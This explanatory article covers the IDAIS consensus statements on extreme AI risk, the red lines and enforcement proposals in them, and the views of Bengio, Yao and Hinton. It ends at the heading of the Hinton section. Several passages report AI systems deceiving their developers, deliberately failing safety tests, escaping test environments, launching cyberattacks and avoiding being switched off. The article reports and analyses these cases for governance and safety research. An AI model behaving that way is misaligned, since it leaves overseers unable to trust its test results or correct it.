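# Turing Award laureates in the International Dialogues on AI Safety

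## The dialogues and which Turing laureates signed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings where scientists from China and the West discuss extreme risks from artificial intelligence (AI) and try to agree on what governments and developers should do about them. The first took place in England in October 2023, and four more have followed in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Each meeting ended in a consensus statement that participants drafted and signed in their own names, and that does not bind any government or company.

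The statements from the dialogues have no legal force, so their influence depends a good deal on who signs them. The best-known signatories are Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, who have all won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. Bengio and Yao helped to start the dialogues and have signed all five statements. Hinton joined at the second dialogue, and it is unclear whether he signed the fifth statement.

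The statements use a few technical terms. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. A red line is something that an AI system must never do or be able to do, such as copying itself without human approval.

### The award and the three laureates

The Association for Computing Machinery, an international society of computer scientists, has given the Turing Award every year since 1966. Often called the Nobel Prize of computing, it rewards fundamental technical work, so winning it doesn't show that someone is a good judge of AI risk, still less of diplomacy. The three laureates came to the subject from rather different backgrounds.

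Yao won in 2000 for work on the theory of computation, the mathematics of what computers can do and how much time, memory or communication they need to do it. That work includes the foundations of cryptography but has little to do with the neural networks behind today's AI. Yao is probably important to the dialogues as much for his position in China as for his research. IDAIS lists him as dean of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the College of AI, both at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which later co-hosted a dialogue.

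Bengio and Hinton shared the 2018 award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Frontier AI is built on it, and the two men are sometimes called the "godfathers of AI", as Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* notes. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and founded Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. He also chairs the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an expert review of the evidence on AI risk. Hinton is professor emeritus at the University of Toronto and won a Nobel Prize in physics in 2024.

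The list of signatories that IDAIS published after the Venice meeting gives the label "Turing Award Winner" only to Bengio, Yao and Hinton. LeCun, who shared the 2018 award with Bengio and Hinton, is not on the list.

### How a dialogue works

Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first dialogue. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI. Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu and the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Two of the convenors were from Western universities and two from Tsinghua. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), they wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare for further cooperation.

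The convenors issued the invitation and lent their reputations, but other people organised the meetings. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, ran the first one with the Ditchley Foundation, which brings people together for private talks across political divides, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded at Berkeley. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who worked with FAR.AI on that meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), which now organises the series. FAR.AI gives the history in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. SAIF began as a fiscally sponsored project, meaning that it operated within FAR.AI's legal and financial structure, and it moved towards independence in the second half of 2024.

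SAIF is a non-profit too, and Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* gives its aim as global coordination that minimises extreme risks and spreads the benefits of AI to everyone. IDAIS adds that SAIF takes no funding from corporate AI labs, though some signatories come from such labs. The Beijing signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the American developer Anthropic, signed in Venice.

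Most of the other participants are professors of computer science or specialists in governance, but some are current or former officials. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has signed several of the statements. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed in Venice, as did Ong Chen Hui, an executive at the Singaporean government agency that regulates media and digital technology. The organisers also sign. The Venice signatories listed by IDAIS include four SAIF staff and the president of the Berggruen Institute, the think tank that co-hosted the meeting. Because these five are among only about thirty signatories, the length of the list is not a good measure of independent support.

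Meetings of this sort are called "Track II" diplomacy, which is contact between people from rival countries who do not officially represent their governments and can therefore float ideas without committing anyone. *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes a kind of safety dialogue that closely matches IDAIS. Participants come from American and Chinese institutions at a minimum, and they discuss catastrophic risks from highly advanced AI. Most have a technical background, and none are official representatives. IDAIS departs slightly from this description because its signatories include the occasional serving official.

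The meetings have followed much the same programme. In Beijing, the scientists spent the first day discussing their research agendas and possible systems of regulation, and produced a statement. On the second day, they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The executives included Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

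Venice followed the same order with a different audience. The first day's sessions covered four topics:

- early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability showing that a model may be near a red line
- AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models
- verification, meaning methods by which outsiders can check that a safety claim is true
- international governance

These discussions became the basis of the text. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that the scientists then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state, who joined for the later part of the programme. In Shanghai the audience was again senior officials and company executives from China. London seems to have had no such session, as neither of the two accounts from Tsinghua mentions one.

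The scientists settle their text before officials see it, which gives some protection against officials weakening it, although Chinese and Western participants may still write with their own governments in mind. The IDAIS accounts leave out who writes the first draft and what happens when someone objects to a sentence. A signature is therefore stronger evidence that a person was willing to endorse the whole text than that they chose any particular phrase.

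Contact continues between meetings. In March 2026, a month before the London dialogue, Heide led a SAIF delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI to discuss AI safety with Yao and others.

### The Pugwash comparison

The obvious precedent for IDAIS is the Pugwash Conferences on nuclear weapons. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and several other scientists published a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. In response, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met two years later in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits the conferences with influence on the bans on chemical and biological weapons and on three treaties that limited nuclear testing, the spread of nuclear weapons and defences against ballistic missiles. The conferences won a Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Noema presents IDAIS as a similarly urgent exchange between China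 and the West.

The comparison with Pugwash fits the laureates in one respect, since some Pugwash scientists had worked on the atomic bomb, and Bengio and Hinton helped create the technology they now warn about. But the comparison comes from Noema, which is sympathetic rather than detached, since the Berggruen Institute publishes it. IDAIS does not mention Pugwash when it describes itself. The closest it comes is a line in the Beijing statement crediting scientific and governmental coordination with helping to avert "thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War. The convenors are not known to have used Pugwash as a model.

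### Who convened, attended and signed

The table shows separately whether each laureate called a meeting, took part in it, or signed the resulting text. Press coverage can easily blur these roles, but someone can sign without travelling to the meeting or attend without signing.

| Dialogue | Hosts and partners | Theme | Bengio | Yao | Hinton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford: Ditchley Park, 18–20 October 2023 | FAR.AI, CHAI, Ditchley Foundation | Joint action on safety research and regulation | Convened and signed | Convened and signed | Did not sign |
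| Beijing: Aman Summer Palace, 10–11 March 2024 | IDAIS names no local host | Red lines for AI development | Took part and signed | Took part and signed | Took part and signed; unclear whether in person |
| Venice: Casa dei Tre Oci, 5–8 September 2024 | SAIF, Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a global public good | Attended and signed | Attended and signed | Signed; attendance unconfirmed |
| Shanghai: 22–25 July 2025 | SAIF, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems and loss of control | Took part remotely and signed | Attended and signed | Attended and signed |
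| London: Royal Society, 17–19 April 2026 | SAIF, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse with the help of AI | Attended and signed | Attended and signed | Unclear |

The first row has the strongest evidence. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints the statement with its nineteen signatories, who include Bengio and Yao but not Hinton. Tsinghua AIR says that over twenty scientists and governance experts attended the meeting and that only some of them signed the statement.

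That meeting ran from 18 to 20 October at Ditchley Park, a country house in Oxfordshire, which is why it is called IDAIS-Oxford. IDAIS dates its entry 31 October, the day the statement came out. Noema mistakenly places the meeting at Bletchley Park. The error is understandable, because the British government held its AI Safety Summit there on 1 and 2 November and the scientists had timed their statement to come out just before it.

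According to the IDAIS roster, all three laureates signed both the Beijing and Venice statements. How Hinton took part is less clear. IDAIS names him among the computer scientists who worked with governance experts during the Beijing event, but doesn't say whether he attended in person. Its description of the Venice event names Bengio and Yao among those who gathered, but not Hinton, so he may have joined by video or only signed the statement.

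In Shanghai the positions were reversed, and IDAIS put Hinton and Yao in its headline. Gu (2025), in *"AI教父"辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉*, a report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, lists Bengio as a remote participant and names all three laureates, along with Russell, as signatories of what the organisers called the Shanghai Consensus. Yao was also dean of one of the meeting's hosts.

The record of who signed in London is incomplete. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao, Bengio, Russell and Zhang among the signatories. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) places the same four at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and reproduces the declaration in full. Neither account mentions Hinton or lists all the signatories in its text. His absence from them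 is only weak evidence that he stayed away, since a university writing about its own professors has little reason to name every foreign guest. Without the full list, it is impossible to say whether Hinton or any other Turing laureate also signed.

Hinton is not one of the convenors, although his name led the publicity for the Shanghai dialogue. The two Tsinghua accounts of the London dialogue, held two and a half years after Ditchley Park, still describe only the original four convenors as founders. Those four stood together at the front of the London group photograph.

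## The red lines and proposals in the five statements

### Oxford: registration, audits and shutdown

The Oxford statement of October 2023 is only a few paragraphs long, but it contains most of the later proposals in some form. Its signatories believed that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity "in the coming decades". They worried that terrorists might soon use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and that future systems might escape human control altogether. They also thought that even systems that did what their designers wanted could destabilise existing institutions.

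Their first remedy was to give governments better information. In the text that CHAI published, they recommended compulsory registration for the creation, sale or use of any model above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives. Governments would monitor large data centres and track AI incidents, and independent auditors would examine the security and safety of frontier models. Developers would also have to tell the authorities how they expected a system to behave in outside tests and after release. This last idea seems good, because a wrong prediction would be a sign that a developer doesn't understand its own system.

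The harshest proposal would require operators to shut down an AI system immediately, along with every copy, if it crossed a red line. Governments would cooperate to make sure that this stayed possible. The signatories did not yet say what the red lines were, but they said developers should satisfy regulators that a system would not cross them, both before release and, for the most advanced models, during training. The Chinese version is a little stronger because developers must prove this to get the regulator's approval, which is close to needing a licence. Bengio also went slightly further in a comment issued with the statement, asking developers to demonstrate safety "before training and deploying" their systems.

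The shutdown rule is hard to apply to the open-source models that the registration rule covers, a problem the Oxford text does not resolve. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has released an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, no government can be sure of finding every copy.

Finally, the signatories asked leading developers to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. They also asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The statement gives no reason for choosing a third. It also does not define safety research, so a company could meet much of the target by relabelling existing work.

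### Beijing: the five red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) specified the red lines that the Oxford text had not. The signatories called the list "non-exhaustive" and meant to add to it at later dialogues.

| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do | What the line covers |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to make copies or better versions of itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Building a new system that is at least about as capable also counts | An ability |
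| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | An action |
| Assisting weapon development | Make people substantially better able to "design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons | An effect on what people can do, or a breach of a treaty |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | An ability |
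| Deception | Be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines | An ability |

As the last column shows, some of the red lines concern what a system can do, and others concern what it does. Read literally, the cyberattack line rules out a model that could carry out a damaging cyberattack on its own, even if its developer has trained it to refuse. The power-seeking line, however, permits a model that could gain power for itself but never tries to.

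Red lines about a model's abilities are stricter than those about its actions, and testers can check them before release by trying to make the model do the forbidden thing under laboratory conditions. But they may also rule out useful systems, since a model that can find and exploit security flaws is valuable to the people who fix them. Red lines about actions avoid that problem, but a regulator may learn of a breach only after the harm is done.

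Later work on red lines separates these categories more clearly. The World Economic Forum (2025), which cites the Beijing statement, distinguishes harmful uses of AI by people from harmful autonomous behaviour by AI systems. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes red lines as enforceable boundaries around "applications, capabilities and behaviors".

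The deception red line protects the tests for the other four. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can copy itself will probably test it. If the model can deliberately fail the test, the result is worthless, and so is every other safety check that relies on how the model behaves when tested. The line does not cover ordinary lies to users, and a model that misleads its designers only occasionally has not crossed it, because the wording requires that it can do so "consistently".

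Before anyone could enforce the list, someone would have to define that word and others, such as "undue" for power and "serious" for financial losses. The signatories knew about this problem and asked for methods to turn the red lines into concrete tests before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them.

### How Beijing proposed to enforce them

Like the Oxford plan, the Beijing enforcement plan starts with registration. The Oxford threshold was a level of capability, which nobody knows for certain until a model exists. In Beijing the signatories added training runs to the register and allowed for a threshold in computing power, which a developer can estimate in advance. A government could therefore learn of a dangerous model before its developer finished making it. The signatories said governments should also have "levers" to limit the distribution and operation of such models,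 but they did not repeat the Oxford demand to terminate every copy.

The second part concerns countries that might not regulate AI adequately. National regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements, an international audit would check each country's rules against the global standard, and access to global markets would depend on passing. A lax government would face pressure because its companies would lose business. The signatories did not say who would run the audit or what would make a large country close its market to another. They wanted multilateral institutions with enforcement powers, and they paired this with a promise to share the benefits of AI broadly, presumably because poorer countries would otherwise see little reason to join.

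Third, developers would have to show convincingly that a model will not cross a red line, rather than regulators having to show that it is dangerous. The statement suggests "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs", which differ a great deal in strength. An evaluation can show that testers failed to push a model over a line, whereas a proof would show that nobody could, at least if its assumptions hold.

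The Beijing signatories kept the one-third figure, calling on developers and government funders to spend at least that share of their AI R&D budgets on safety.

### Venice: a system of warnings and safety cases

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) covers institutions in the most detail of the first three statements. In economics, a global public good benefits every country, regardless of who pays for it. The signatories asked states to cooperate on AI safety separately from their competition over AI capabilities, and they made three proposals.

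The first was a set of emergency preparedness agreements. National safety authorities would meet through a new international body and commit to registering models, reporting incidents and drawing up contingency plans. They would also agree on tripwires, warning signs that would trigger a response. At first the body would mostly coordinate, but it could later set standards for verification and help enforce them through market access, as in the Beijing plan. Hinton and Bengio have kept pressing for something similar. In October 2026 they joined 400 scientists in asking for a global oversight body, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026).

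The second proposal, a "Safety Assurance Framework", adds early-warning thresholds to the red lines. It is easiest to follow with an imagined company that is about to train a large model:

1. The company registers the model with its government and declares the training run.
2. It tests the model regularly for dangerous capabilities. If the model stays below every early-warning threshold, limited testing is enough. Suppose, though, that this one can carry out most of a serious cyberattack and needs a person's help with only one or two steps. It has not crossed the Beijing line, which concerns autonomous attacks, but it is close enough to have passed a threshold.
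3. The company now has to write a safety case. In Venice this meant a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. For a sufficiently advanced model it should also discuss the company itself, including whether its incentives favour safety.
4. Independent auditors check the company's claims, with access to its staff, systems and records. The government could also require outside experts to approve the safety case before the company trains the model further or releases it.
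5. After release, automated checks follow the model's behaviour and test whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. If the case assumed that the model would never run a power station and somebody connects it to one, the model should shut down safely.
6. If there is a serious incident, the company reports it and the authorities follow a contingency plan that they have already coordinated with other countries.

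The signatories wrote that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. Thresholds are therefore set short of the red lines, because a regulator who waited for a clear breach might notice it too late. Thresholds also limit the regulatory burden, as most models would never need a safety case.

The weak point is the third step, which asks developers for a safety case. Safety cases for bridges and aircraft rest on well-understood physics, but the Venice signatories admitted that the science needed to control very advanced AI did not yet exist. Nobody yet knew how to write a safety case for the most capable systems. That could be a reason to hold such systems back until somebody does, but it could also lead regulators to accept weaker documents as safety cases.

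The third proposal dealt with trust between countries. Neither China nor the United States has any particular reason to believe a safety case from the other's companies. The signatories therefore wanted global funds for research on verification, so that a state could check a developer's test results, and eventually another state's declarations, without seeing commercial or military secrets. They mentioned independent audits, tamper-resistant logs of software activity and mechanisms built into AI chips. They thought this was achievable because trusted verification has allowed rival states to commit to agreements before.

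The request for money also became part of the proposal for the funds, which were to grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI R&D, with contributions from governments, philanthropists and companies. This is vaguer than the earlier request for a third, and not quite the same, because it covers independent research and sets no minimum for a developer's in-house spending.

Some Chinese developers have since taken up similar ideas. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the next dialogue, published a risk framework in 2025 with red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as self-replication and strategic deception. Concordia AI, a group that follows AI safety in China, co-wrote the framework, and its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the framework as resembling the safety frameworks used elsewhere.

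### Shanghai: deception as a present fact

The Shanghai signatories claimed, as the earlier texts had not, that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Capability means that a system could do this, while propensity means that it tends to. According to IDAIS, the statement supports the claim with several examples and case studies. The behavior it describes is similar to the Beijing red line on deception but not the same, because a system can occasionally undermine a safety measure and still be unable to mislead its designers consistently.

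As Gu reports the argument, AI may soon surpass human intelligence, and the evidence that present systems deceive their developers suggests that such an AI could escape human control or help criminals, with catastrophic results. This is an extrapolation, because today's cases of deception show that the problem is real but can't by themselves show whether it will grow or shrink as systems improve and developers learn to train them better. The signatories were fairly careful here, writing that advanced future systems "may" deceive humans and escape control.

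They asked developers to give assurance that their advanced models are safe, through rigorous evaluation, attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring before and after release. This request summarises the Venice framework. They also asked countries to agree on verifiable global red lines for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate the standards and the checking. The emphasis is now on behaviour, whereas three of the five red lines in the Beijing list concerned abilities. Red lines about behaviour can remain in force as models grow more capable, but they are hard to verify because no finite number of tests can show that a system will never do something.

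The last request was for research on AI that is safe by design, meaning built to be safe from the start. Most existing safeguards, such as filters that block certain answers, are added to a finished model, and the Oxford signatories had already complained that users easily get around them. These safeguards look even weaker if the model itself is working against them.

Concordia AI judged that much of the Shanghai text repeated earlier statements and that the new element was its sense of urgency. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a separate appeal to governments, also claims that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively.

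### London: attacks by people who use AI

In April 2026 the scientists shifted their focus from AI systems that act against their makers to people who use AI to attack others. The London text, which Tsinghua AIR reproduces in English and Chinese, concerns "non-state actors", from criminal groups to lone individuals. AI enables more people to do harm and increases the worst harm they can do.

The statement contains an unusually specific forecast that, if present trends continue, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" will have access to "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year, by about April 2027. The signatories pointed out that frontier systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and do in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks.

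Several of the forecast's terms are vague. "Certain" capabilities could be many or few, and gaining access to a capability is different from using it. The official Chinese translation renders "minimal capacity" as extremely limited resources, while Tsinghua University's English summary refers to minimal technical capacity. A rich gang without programmers would fit only the second description. A separate prediction, that "significant damage" from AI-enabled cyberattacks is likely in the coming year, should be easier to judge.

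The main remedy is to slow the release of the most dangerous models. Governments and developers would jointly set thresholds of cyber capability, and a model that exceeded one would have to undergo testing and perhaps a delay before wider release. The signatories wanted a "legal compact" to make this binding because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough. They did not say who would join the compact or what the penalty would be for breaking it.

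Besides allowing time for testing, the delay would let developers give trusted defenders, such as maintainers of important software, early access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had the same tool. After general release, developers would check the identity of users who wanted the model's most advanced cyber abilities and monitor for misuse.

None of this works for an open-weight model after its release. The London signatories addressed this problem, which the Oxford text had not discussed. They called such releases "irreversible" and wanted safeguards in place beforehand. For cyber capabilities, these were testing and delay. For biology, they recommended filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data so that the published model never learns it, though they conceded that filtering would only slow the spread of this knowledge.

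The London statement presents the biological threat as less immediate than the cyber threat. The signatories wrote that two years earlier, PhD-level experts had easily beaten frontier systems at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments, but that the systems now did better than the experts. By mid-2025, AI could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. This falls short of enabling an amateur to make a pathogen, and the statement uses "may" for the biological threat but "will" in its cyber forecast.

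One of the biological proposals doesn't depend on AI developers. Companies that make DNA and other genetic material to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and the signatories wanted governments to make this screening comprehensive and mandatory. Screening can stop an attacker who has already got a design from an AI system, whichever model it came from. It needs international coordination because an attacker can otherwise order from a country that doesn't require screening.

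### What changed between Oxford and London

The signatories described the danger as more immediate in later statements. At Oxford in 2023 they wrote of existential risk in the coming decades, though they also warned about near-term misuse. By Venice they thought that catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time". In Shanghai they described deceptive systems that already existed, and in London they wrote that AI-enabled cyberattacks were "already upon us".

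The move from loss of control to misuse was more abrupt. Four of the five Beijing lines concern what an AI system might do by itself, while the fifth, on weapons, is mainly about what a system might help people do. The Shanghai statement was mostly about loss of control. The London statement, nine months later, covered that subject only in a warning near the end, where the signatories presented the trouble with cyberattacks as a lesson for later risks. Each dialogue had its own theme, so the shift may reflect the choice of topic more than a change of mind.

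The remedy also changed, from a ban to a more practical but less ambitious request. The London text does not use the phrase "red line". In Beijing, the signatories wanted no AI system to give people substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction. In London, they planned for models with dangerous biological abilities and asked developers to restrict those abilities to vetted users until better defences were ready.

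The one-third figure appeared in the first two statements and became "a significant fraction" in the Venice statement. The London statement omits it, and its signatories asked governments for sustained funding of safety research without naming an amount. Neither IDAIS nor Concordia AI mentions a spending target in its summary of the Shanghai statement. The organisers have not publicly explained why they dropped the figure, which was the easiest of all the requests for an outsider to check.

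## How Bengio, Yao and Hinton each see the risk

The three laureates have signed similar demands for different reasons. Bengio attributes the risk to the way developers train AI, and wants to replace it with a method that produces systems without goals. Yao worries that AI lacks the mathematical guarantees of ordinary algorithms. Hinton doubts that people can stay in charge of something much smarter than they are, and hopes to build AI that cares about people.

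### Bengio: goals that nobody chose

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) admits that he used to play down his colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe his work was harmless. The release of ChatGPT changed his mind, because AI was much further along than he had assumed and nobody knew how to control it.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, from September 2026, Bengio discusses a series of incidents in which AI agents, systems that act in the world as well as answering questions, escaped their test environments and launched cyberattacks. His explanation of the danger starts with training. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A dangerous goal can enter at either stage without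 anyone choosing it. In the first, the model imitates text written by people who want to survive and control their circumstances. In the second, human raters reward answers they like, which are not always true, and this is why chatbots flatter their users.

Some goals are also useful for reaching almost any other goal. An agent can't finish its task if it is switched off, so training it to finish tasks may also train it to avoid being switched off. Bengio calls words like "seek" and "try" shorthand for this mechanism and makes no claim that AI is conscious. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding ways to reach their goals, so he expects the misbehaviour to get worse unless developers change how they train them. He presents these ideas as hypotheses, and the incidents are much better established than his explanation of them.

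At a meeting at UN headquarters the same month, Bengio said that serious risk requires three things together: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that let the system act. According to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), he thought it "almost certain" that some AIs would get through our defences if capabilities kept growing and nobody solved alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend. Such a system might not need to defeat computer security, because it could persuade a person to help. Most IDAIS proposals limit what AI can do or where it can act, while Bengio's own research tries to remove the misaligned goal.

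### Scientist AI

His alternative is "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts events without trying to bring any of them about. A detective can predict what a burglar will do without wanting to burgle anyone, and Bengio thinks a machine could have the same detachment. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed the idea, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, worked out the safety argument. The design has three stages:

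1. Software sorts the training data by what kind of evidence it is. Suppose someone writes online that a drug is safe. An ordinary language model learns to write similar sentences. Scientist AI would record as fact only that this person made the claim, and would treat the drug's safety as an open question. A story in which a robot pleads for its life likewise becomes evidence about what people write, and the system has no reason to copy the robot.
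2. A neural network called the Predictor estimates how likely each open claim is to be true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a perfect reasoner would reach by starting from a prior belief and updating it on all the evidence. A second component, the Explainer, can suggest intermediate claims, rather like the steps of a proof, which the Predictor then scores. People can read these steps.
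3. A guardrail decides what leaves the system. It compares the chance of harm from giving an answer with the chance of harm from withholding it, and withholds the answer if the difference is above a set threshold.

The guardrail could also supervise other companies' agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would forecast the likely consequences before the agent could go ahead.

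The design depends on developers never training the Predictor on the effects of its own answers, a rule Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. If developers rewarded a system whenever its forecasts came true, it could earn a reward by predicting a bank run and thereby causing one. The Predictor learns only from a fixed set of data, so training never favours a false answer for its effects.

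Could training still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident? Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

To define *R*, they group all possible Predictors by their score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

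They expect a small *R* because a catastrophe that is hard to bring about would require the Predictor to underestimate the danger repeatedly, in ways that fit together, and very few random networks would do that. They expect a small *C* because nothing in training rewards such a pattern.

This is a good argument for preferring the design to current methods, but it isn't yet a guarantee. Bengio and colleagues argue that the two numbers are small but haven't measured them in a working system. They set out requirements for the sorting software in the first stage but don't supply a finished algorithm. They also concede that the network might hold knowledge it can't put into words, which the Explainer would miss. The proof doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, or agents built on top of the Predictor. The last gap is serious because agents are what the leading companies most want to build.

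Scientist AI closely fits the Venice request for quantitative safety cases and the Shanghai request for AI that is safe by design.

### LawZero and Bengio's politics

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). By September 2026 it had CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, as The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports. Bengio says he has a plan to raise billions more. LawZero is still small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres that AI developers have announced.

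Bengio has become more hopeful, at least in public. In February 2026 he told Transformer, in *The ball is in policymakers' hands*, that he really didn't know whether anyone would solve alignment in time. In his October letter he wrote that he had "never been more confident" of a path to AI that stays under human control. The letter was partly a recruitment pitch for LawZero, which may explain some of the difference. He also complained in it of a lack of time, so he may believe that the path exists and still doubt that his team will finish the work soon enough.

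Bengio's political demands now go further than the IDAIS statements. In his speech at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, he repeated the request that developers prove to independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy. He added that frontier AI should need a licence, as medicine, aviation and nuclear energy do, and that its developers should have to carry liability insurance. An insurer would lose money by underestimating the risk, so it would be a useful check on a safety case that a developer writes about its own product. Bengio also named the concentration of power as a global threat, alongside misuse and loss of control, which the IDAIS statements are mostly about.

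He disagrees more sharply with some of his fellow signatories about whether safety researchers should work at frontier companies. The October letter asks researchers who put safety first to leave these companies, because safety work there is not slowing the race enough. Yet some people who have signed IDAIS statements with him work at such companies.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio has a more neutral role as chair of the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) produced the second edition with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its senior advisers included Hinton and the other three IDAIS convenors, Yao, Russell and Zhang.

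Unlike the IDAIS statements, the report makes no specific policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The IDAIS signatories have in effect chosen to act early. When Bengio argued for an international agreement, he told Transformer that he was speaking as a researcher, not as the report's chair.

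The report still provides evidence for some of the IDAIS proposals. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A similar concern underlies the Beijing red line on deception. But according to its disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair or any individual adviser, so it is poor evidence of what Hinton or Yao thinks.

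### Yao: no theoretical guarantees

Yao has said less about AI risk in English than the other two. His clearest comments come from an interview at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, which Jin reported in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (2025). Yao said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, was arriving faster than expected. He said it would bring many commercial applications, which made safety more important because AI, unlike traditional algorithm design, has no theoretical guarantees.

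This worry is natural for someone with Yao's background. Computer scientists can prove that a sorting algorithm will put any list in order, and cryptographers can often prove that breaking a code is at least as hard as solving some well-studied mathematical problem. No one has a comparable proof that a large neural network will behave well, and testers can only check the situations they think of. Yao's argument is probably the least speculative of the three laureates' arguments, since it would hold even if AI never developed its own goals or became smarter than people.

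Yao was more guarded about loss of control. He said that several experts expected AGI to become smarter than humans and difficult to control, but Jin does not report him giving a probability or saying how far he agreed. *Yao Qizhi* (2025), another account of the conference, also reports that he attributed the idea to AI experts. He had discussed AI safety and alignment with Russell at a conference in Beijing in June 2023, four months before the first IDAIS meeting, according to Wallstreetcn's *Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023).

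Yao described safety governance as a long-term project. He thought nobody could predict how AI would change society, but that people everywhere could live better if governments and others managed its safety well. He also said Shanghai had the right timing, location and people to attract foreign experts and become one of the world's most important centres for AI safety governance. The main IDAIS proposals include no such claim about any city. Yao was born in Shanghai and runs an institute there, so he is not a neutral judge.

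The IDAIS proposal closest to Yao's reasoning is the Beijing suggestion that developers might offer mathematical proofs of safety. Yao noted that AI lacks guarantees, but he is not reported to have said in Shanghai that developers must provide them before release.

### Hinton: why the off switch may fail

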